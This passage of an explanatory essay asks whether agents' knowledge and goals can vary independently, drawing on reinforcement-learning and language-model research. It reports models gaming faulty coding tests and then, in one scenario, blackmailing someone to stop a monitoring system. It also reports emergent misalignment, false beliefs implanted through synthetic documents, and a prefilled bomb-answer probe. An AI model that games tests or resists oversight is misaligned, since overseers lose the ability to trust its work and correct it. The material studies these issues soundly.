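| Successor representation | how much each turn leads to each place; what each place is worth | switches at once | goes left until it relearns |
| Planner | where each move leads; what each place is worth | switches at once | switches at once |

The successor learner's scores also depend on its past goals. Suppose the right passage has a side door to some salt, which the learner has always ignored in favour of the water. Its score for reaching salt after a right turn is then 0. If salt became worth 20, the planner would turn right and use the side door, but the successor learner would still calculate a value of 3.6 for turning right and go left. So its goals can change without altering its stored scores, but those scores may be of little use for the new goal.

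### Models that keep only what matters for reward

A planner's goals can also shape its model. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play chess, Go and Atari games without being given a model of their rules. It converts its observations into an internal state, then uses that state to predict the reward for a move, the total reward to expect later, and the move that a search through future positions would choose. Its training doesn't require the internal state to contain enough information to redraw the board.

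Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning with it gives the same values as planning with the real environment, for the range of behaviour they are considering. Such a model can leave out the colour of the maze's walls if colour never affects reward, and it can merge things that are worth the same. If some mazes have cheese on the left and others have bread, each worth 10, the model needs to represent only something worth 10 on the left. If cheese then loses its value, a planner with this model would fail the test that an ordinary planner passes. It couldn't work out whether to turn left, because the model doesn't distinguish cheese from bread.

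The term "world model" covers systems whose knowledge depends on their goals to different degrees. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the term to learned simulators and video generators, among others, and notes that models may represent different parts of the world depending on what helps with prediction and decisions.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

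The model-free learner does well in its maze, so an agent with one fixed goal may need no world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals does need one. They made these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and its rules don't change over time.
- The agent can always see which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other.
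- It has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random.
- It receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. An observer tells a robot to press a green or a red button and then pull the lever ten times. If the robot presses green, it succeeds when the door opens at most *r* times. If it presses red, it succeeds when the door opens more than *r* times. The robot can't affect how often the lever works, so it does best to press the button whose condition is more likely to be met. When *r* is 2, the probability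 of success is 0.38 for green and 0.62 for red. When *r* is 3, it is 0.65 for green and 0.35 for red. A perfect robot therefore switches from red to green as *r* rises from 2 to 3. An observer who knows only that it switched there can work out that the lever opens the door between about 26 and 36 per cent of the time. More pulls would narrow this range.

For an imperfect agent, if *p* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

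√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

With *p* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be about 0.07. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, must encode the probability to within about 0.02 if it achieves that success rate on goals with 10,001 steps. But with *p* = 0.01, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about such rare events.

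Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, these agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error was still low and fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If a robot only ever has to open the door with its next action, it only needs to know which of two levers is more likely to work. It would make the same choice whether their chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer may be unable to recover anything about the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

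Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing behaviour alone isn't enough to separate an agent's goals from its planning, but in this result the observer sets the goals and relies on the agent's competence to recover its world model. If the agent is competent only by the standards of its own mistaken model, the same procedure recovers that model instead of an accurate one.

The theorem less clearly shows that knowledge and goals can change independently. The goal can change freely because the agent, by definition, takes it as an input. But the proof shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent stores it in one place or uses it to plan. In principle, the agent could be an enormous table with an entry for each combination of goal and history. If the lever's spring weakened, someone would have to correct entries for many goals, much as the owner of the table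 controller had to rewrite its list.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent allowed to do worse than that could toss a coin between the two buttons every time, which would reveal nothing about the lever. The extension also covers agents that can't fully see which state they are in, which is surprising because such an agent might achieve a goal without ever finding out. The extension holds because the observer states the goals in terms of the real states, and because moving about at random is good enough when speed doesn't matter. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals concern only what the agent observes, and may fail if slow success counts for less.

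### States that depend on goals

Richens and colleagues take the environment's states as given. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that for people and animals, goals determine what counts as a state. Someone crossing a busy road attends to the crossing and the signal, while someone hailing a taxi attends to which cars are taxis and whether they are free. Amir and colleagues take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects together as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

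In their theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions belong to the same state if the goal ranks them equally, so a change of goal can change the states. Suppose six routes lead from a woman's house to the park. If she only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one state. If she also wants coffee, the routes that pass her favourite café belong to one state and the rest to another. On this account, description and evaluation arise together, so there is no neutral list of states to which she later adds a reward.

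This would count against a difference in kind between the part of an agent that describes and the part that evaluates. But when the woman starts to want coffee, she has to know which routes pass the café, and the single state "routes to the park" doesn't contain that information, so it has to come from somewhere else. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which gives the probability of each observation after any sequence of events and doesn't depend on the goal. Their theory therefore explains how goals could determine an agent's categories, but it still relies on separate knowledge of what leads to what.

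They also cite evidence that the brain's maps of places change with an animal's current task, and predict that agents whose states are defined by goals would learn long sequences of steps faster than ordinary reward-driven learners. Maps that change with the task would fit their theory, but an animal could also have a stable map and use different parts of it for different tasks.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that must be ready to pursue very many goals, so the disagreement with them is smaller than it looks. As the number of goals an agent may have to pursue grows, its categories can depend less on any one of them. For example, a woman who might want coffee, shade or a post box on any given day needs to distinguish routes by all three.

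### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

An agent that can take on many goals with the same knowledge is a limited example of knowledge and goals combining freely. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a much broader claim, the orthogonality thesis, that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could, for example, have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

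By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He noted that the Humean theory would support his thesis. Without it, someone could object that enough intelligence would lead an agent to certain beliefs, perhaps about right and wrong, and that these beliefs would then motivate it. But he thought the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false, and *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* reads him in the same way. He gave three possibilities:

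- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do.
- It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs.
- It might work so differently from a human being that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

If an intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs, the thesis can still hold for intelligence. But it would not hold for every body of knowledge if some moral knowledge motivates everyone who has it, because an agent with that knowledge can't have just any set of motives. Overriding desires would avoid this problem only if another desire could outweigh the moral belief's influence. A follower of Kant could accept that, since on Kant's view someone who respects the moral law may still break it.

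The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the use of the orthogonality thesis in arguments that AI threatens human survival. These arguments also claim that machines may become far more intelligent than people and escape human control. Müller and Cannon think this claim requires human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a goal. If so, the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses and the conclusion doesn't follow.

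Bostrom had partly anticipated this, saying that a system might be very powerful without being fully rational. A machine could perhaps win a war or corner a market through planning alone. Even if it reflected on its goals, it would need a standard to judge them by, and if its only standard was how much sand it would count, it would conclude that it should keep counting. Müller and Cannon could answer that people seem able to judge their goals by more than the goals they already have. This is the dispute between Hume and Kant, which nothing about machines has settled.

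The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom added in a note that it doesn't imply that giving a highly intelligent agent a particular goal would be easy.

### The agent that ran past the coin

One experiment shows why it may be hard. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skill in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. They distinguished it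 from a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that runs past a coin will sometimes hit it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, and a comparison agent in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at staying alive.

Nothing in the training levels distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", so a designer who watched only those levels couldn't have told which goal the agent was learning. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. These results are evidence that small differences in training can produce agents with much the same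 skill but different goals.

The coin experiments don't show that the agent has a separate internal goal. Langosco and colleagues inferred the goal from behaviour, and had to run further tests to rule out that the agent was heading for the tall wall behind the coin. Their agents combined an actor, which chose moves, with a critic, which predicted reward. In place of the coin, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value a location, so it would be misleading to say that the agent had one goal that someone could find and correct.

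An agent can also come to treat a means as an end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the levels instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra keys.

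Newer work has looked for ways to prevent such failures. Training usually aims for the highest average reward. If the coin gives a reward of 10 and is away from the right-hand end in only one level in 1,000, an agent that always misses it there loses just 0.01 on average, which may be too little for training to correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that instead minimises an agent's largest expected shortfall from the best possible score. The shortfall in the rare levels is 10, so an agent that ignores the coin does badly by this measure. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur under the usual aim but not under this one. Existing methods based on shortfalls did better in tests on simple grids, but they didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

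Skill and goal are also harder to separate in agents that choose their own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses planners that propose a target and then estimate whether they can reach it. Such a planner may pursue a bad target because it misjudges what it can reach, so better estimates reduce failures of both skill and goal choice.

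In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when training changes an agent's goal. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most of the agents were then trained again, with either the same object or a different one as the goal. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and for about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

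Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line usually favoured colour over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue. Goals from the first period of training persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and gave less weight to what was new about the second goal.

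Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history, using a model with only ten changing quantities for networks with 4.8 million parameters. They trained each agent once, with one kind of network and only in mazes, so other systems may behave differently. But in these agents, some of the old goal remained after training towards a new one, whereas resetting a thermostat replaces the old setting entirely.

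## Knowledge and goals in language models

Brown and Young's agents kept part of an old goal when training gave them a new one. Language models can do something similar, because developers first train them to predict text and then to behave in particular ways.

In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a computer program, and predicts what comes next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the result a base model. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the next word, but the document has "Lyon". Training adjusts the model to make "Lyon" more probable and leaves the document as it is. Because training always changes the model to match the text, a base model seems to have a purely mind-to-world direction of fit.

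The direction of fit is less clear when a language model writes. It predicts the next word, adds a word drawn from that prediction, and predicts again from the longer text, so its predictions help to produce what they are about. But this alone doesn't give it a goal. If a story about a wedding drifts towards a murder, a base model continues with the murder and doesn't try to return to the wedding. It can use the same knowledge of locks to continue a burglar's diary or a police report. In a sense, the same knowledge can be freely combined with different goals, though the goals belong to the characters.

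Developers then train the model further on example conversations and reward suitable answers. If someone now asks the model how to build a bomb, it refuses. We could describe any of its refusals by saying either that it wants to refuse, or that it strongly expects the assistant in the conversation to refuse and writes what it expects.

To test a model's direction of fit, an experimenter can create a mismatch by writing the opening of the assistant's answer, "Certainly, the first step is", and letting the model continue. If the model only predicts a refusal, this opening is evidence that the assistant will help make a bomb, and the model should continue in the same way. If refusal is its goal, it should stop and refuse. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may have learned to predict that assistants correct themselves. But if the model returned to refusing from many different openings,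 refusal would be an outcome it steers towards, and so a goal in the sense used here.

### Tests for beliefs and desires

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that very simple creatures could pass this test, which doesn't require consciousness.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies this test together with a related one from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Stalnaker defines a desire as a tendency to act on one's beliefs about how to get something, and a belief as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true.

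Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main examples are language agents, programs that combine a language model with text files recording what the agent has observed, planned and set out to do. In 2023 Park and colleagues put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One began with the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party as a goal. On their account, an agent believes something if its memory contains a sentence stating it, and desires something if its memory contains a sentence that states it after the words "You desire that".

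The design of these agents makes it easy to change their knowledge and goals separately. A programmer could replace the party with a chess tournament and leave the agent's memories of its neighbours alone. But a language model processes the sentences about both, and its training affects how it responds to them. If the file listed poisoning the guests as one of the agent's goals, the model might refuse to plan the meal. So the file only partly determines the agent's goals.

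Other theories are harder for machines to satisfy. On theories that define desire in terms of pleasure, a system without feelings would have no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that believing partly consists in dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system that behaved like a believer without experiencing anything would be a borderline case of belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models represent the world internally and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but their overall conclusion is tentative.

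The philosopher David Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he defines a quasi-belief exactly as an interpretationist defines a belief, but only as a stipulation. In the talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers adds that the quasi-agent a user talks to is tied to the memory of one conversation. The same model might therefore help one user sell a house and another buy it, with the same general knowledge but opposite quasi-desires.

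Any test based only on behaviour faces the problem, raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, that many combinations of goals and planning fit the same behaviour. Chalmers has also proposed looking for beliefs and desires inside the system, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes one such method. It lists the typical functions of beliefs, desires and intentions, and classifies an internal state if it fits exactly one list. The paper expresses doubt that current tools for examining models can apply this method successfully in typical cases. A model's expectation that the assistant will refuse might also fit two lists, and the method would then leave it unclassified.

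### False facts that guide action

Researchers can make a model act on a false claim by training it on synthetic documents, which another model writes as though the claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they used 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To see how much this claim affected the model's work on other tasks, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

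Most of the implanted facts guided the model's work on such tasks. The model also usually held to them during a four-turn debate with another model, and when told to answer from common sense because its training had included something false. Claims that contradicted basic science or history were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

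The cake example supports the idea that a model's beliefs can change independently of its goals, since the model was apparently still trying to program a useful oven, but with a different belief about cakes. The change isn't perfectly contained, however. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that models trained this way on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

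Sutradhar and Roger tried to build one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about. They then tested it on facts it had never seen and measured how often its answers acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

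The original model sometimes went along with a false fact too, but it almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. It may have treated the fact as an instruction to play along. To find out whether the trained model did the same without saying so, Sutradhar and Roger translated activity in its middle layers into words and counted those like "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model dealt with a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare for a false fact as for a true one. This is some evidence that the trained model believed the facts rather than obeying an instruction. But a user who challenged it could talk it out of a fact more easily than they could a model trained on that fact alone.

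They also rewarded a version of the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. This raised its scores, but they warn that training a model to do well on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. The model may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more firmly.

### Information that does not reach the action

A model can also contain the right information and fail to use it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid where it needed a key to open a door and reach a goal. They trained simple programs to read from the model's internal activity where it was and whether it had the key. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position.

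They then measured the gap between the model's beliefs and its actions as the expected value it lost by not taking the best action given its estimated beliefs. Suppose the model is 80 per cent confident that left leads to the key and 20 per cent confident that right does, and the key is worth 1. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right 0.2, so the model loses 0.6 if it goes right. If it knew for certain where the key was, it could always get 1, which is 0.2 more than the expected value of going left.

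Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The gap was smaller with reasoning even though the estimated beliefs became less precise. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still moved towards it. Like Aristotle's idle doctor, the model seems to have had relevant knowledge that didn't determine what it did.

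The numbers depend on how well the researchers identified what the model valued. Their estimate predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may be an error about the model's values. Because the researchers changed neither the model's goals nor its knowledge, the study is better evidence that information can be present without controlling action than that goals and knowledge can change independently.

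### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to change one behaviour can also change its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws also made it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects (recounted in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training concerned only code, but the model apparently learned something closer to a general willingness to do harm.

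Jose and Stastny produced a similar effect by rewarding Llama-3.3-70B for cheating. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. The model learned to cheat, and then behaved worse in other situations, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. But when a line in the training prompt changed what cheating meant by saying it was acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat without becoming more misaligned elsewhere.

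They then tried to give the model this context in advance, as a belief, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model passed tests for the new belief, even in debate, and approved of cheating more than before. After it learned to cheat, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without training on the documents.

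The scores rose in this failed attempt, though they should have stayed about the same if the belief and the model's goals were independent. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misconduct. In another experiment, documents linking cheating with particular ethical views did lead cheating models to adopt those views. These results look more like entanglement than independence, in that what a model has learned about an action affects which goals it acquires by performing it.

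Text about AI systems can have a similar effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a language model from scratch and then asked each what an AI assistant would do in thousands of difficult situations. One version read ordinary text, and another read text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI. In the other two, about 1 per cent of the text consisted of invented documents about AI systems that behaved either badly or well. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices:

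| Training text | Situations that the documents could cover | Situations with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

All four versions then went through the same further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on documents about good behaviour still made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version. Training on the extra documents lowered scores on standard tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

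The model's choices changed a great deal while its general abilities hardly changed, which supports the view that a model's goals can change independently of its knowledge. But the researchers changed those choices by changing what the model read about AI. If a model writes what it expects an assistant to do, then what it learns about assistants also affects how it behaves. Its knowledge of chemistry may be separate from its goals even if its beliefs about AI are not.

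Before the further training, a model's misaligned choice might also be only a prediction of how an AI would act, and the prediction might even be correct, given the stories people write about AI. The effects may not last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some researchers found that similar effects survived later training, while Korbak and colleagues found that they tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

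*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes closer to changing a model's outlook without changing its factual knowledge. The researchers trained models to play an ordinary person talking to a counsellor and to react as someone with a particular positive or negative belief would. The beliefs then affected behaviour on unrelated tasks in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. In two models, accuracy on factual questions differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between the positive and negative versions. In a third, the negative versions scored 1.5 to 5.5 points lower. These results also give rough support to the idea that outlook and knowledge can change independently. One effect was the opposite of what was expected, as models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often than those with negative beliefs.

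### Preferences that don't make a model try harder

Researchers have also tried to measure models' preferences by having them choose between pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that models' choices were consistent enough to fit a utility function, especially in larger models. But models can also favour an option for its position or respond to small changes in wording. If a model chooses to save pandas only when that option comes first, it is hard to call this a desire to save them. To account for these effects, Tice and colleagues put each of their questions in eight formats, reversing the order of the options in half of them.

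Even a model that chooses consistently may not be motivated by what it chooses. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested seven models on four writing tasks, including persuasive essays and grant abstracts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving 60 giant pandas, and others low. Judges compared the entries without seeing the prompts.

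No model reliably wrote better for an outcome it preferred, and even the chance to save 1,000 human lives made no difference. The models could write better, and did when the prompt told them to try their hardest. After this instruction, 88.1 per cent of the 59 measured features of the text moved in the direction the judges favoured, compared with 52.5 per cent for preferred outcomes, which is about chance.

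One reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was invented. The author replied that models wrote worse when the prize was something harmful, such as research on biological weapons, so they did respond to the outcomes described. This result isn't decisive, because training may have taught the models to react to any mention of weapons, even in a story.

A Humean might say that the models' choices express something like judgments about which outcomes are better, without the desires that would make them act. The models might still have other desires, such as to do what the user asks. The experiment didn't change the models' preferences, so it doesn't test whether preferences and knowledge can change independently. It does show that a ranking of outcomes can exist without influencing action the way a desire usually does.

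### A predictor without goals

If a system had a language model's knowledge but no goals, people could use it without worrying about what it might try to achieve. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and colleagues proposed such a system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model, which produces theories to explain observations, and a separate part that uses the theories to answer questions. It would track its uncertainty instead of relying on a single theory. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to develop the idea.

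One proposed use is to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose a laboratory blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Scientist AI gives one theory a probability of 0.9, and on that theory the chance of harm is 0.001. It gives a rival theory a probability of 0.1, and on that one the chance is 0.2. The overall chance of harm is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

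so the laboratory blocks the action. A system that used only the more probable theory would have allowed it. The aim of avoiding harm lies in the 1 per cent limit, which people set, and they can change it without changing the forecasts.

The plan for a Scientist AI fits the Humean view well, since a system with beliefs and no desires should have no motive to act. But the language agents in Smallville show that a fairly simple program can turn a text predictor into something that pursues a goal, such as holding a party. A Scientist AI would therefore stay without goals only as long as nobody connected it to such a program.

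A good predictor must also model people who have goals, including dishonest people. When asked to continue a fraudster's letter, a base model will write convincingly fraudulent text. Bengio and colleagues want their system to explain such text, for example by working out why someone would write the letter, instead of imitating it. This would avoid the problem Tice and colleagues found, as long as the system didn't treat descriptions of AI as predictions about its own answers.

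### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even honest answers can affect the world. Suppose Scientist AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month, and worried customers withdraw their money in response. A forecast of 0.5 would make the probability of failure 0.5, and a forecast of 0.9 would make it 0.9, so either forecast would be accurate.

A common way to score a forecast is to subtract the squared error from 1. A forecast of *p* scores 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the bank fails and 1 − *p*² if it survives. When the forecast makes itself true, its average score is

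*p* × [1 − (1 − *p*)²] + (1 − *p*) × [1 − *p*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)

which is 0.75 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.91 for a forecast of 0.9. A predictor that chose its forecasts by their scores would say 0.9 and help to ruin the bank. A forecast of 0.1 would also score 0.91, so the predictor would have no preference for ruin over survival. It would only favour outcomes that are easier to predict, but that is enough to give it a goal.

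Whether a predictor would choose in this way depends on how its developers train it. One method compares each forecast with what happened and moves later forecasts towards that outcome. If the forecast is 0.5, the bank fails half the time, so the corrections cancel out on average. If the forecast is 0.9, the bank fails nine times in ten, and nine small upward corrections balance one large downward correction. This method therefore doesn't push the predictor from 0.5 to 0.9. Another method tries out different forecasts and reinforces those that score best, which favours 0.9 over 0.5. Both methods use the same scoring rule, but the second rewards a forecast for its effects. A developer who trained several predictors by the first method and kept the one with the highest score could accidentally reward forecasts for their effects too.

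One remedy is to ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. This question can have a single answer, such as 0.02, which the predictor can't influence. But once customers read the forecast, it may no longer describe their bank. Developers would also have to keep some forecasts secret to check them.

If the forecast does affect the bank, direction of fit doesn't determine which number to publish, because either 0.5 or 0.9 would match the world. The bank's customers would presumably prefer 0.1, which would be just as accurate, but choosing it because they prefer it requires a preference about what happens to the bank.
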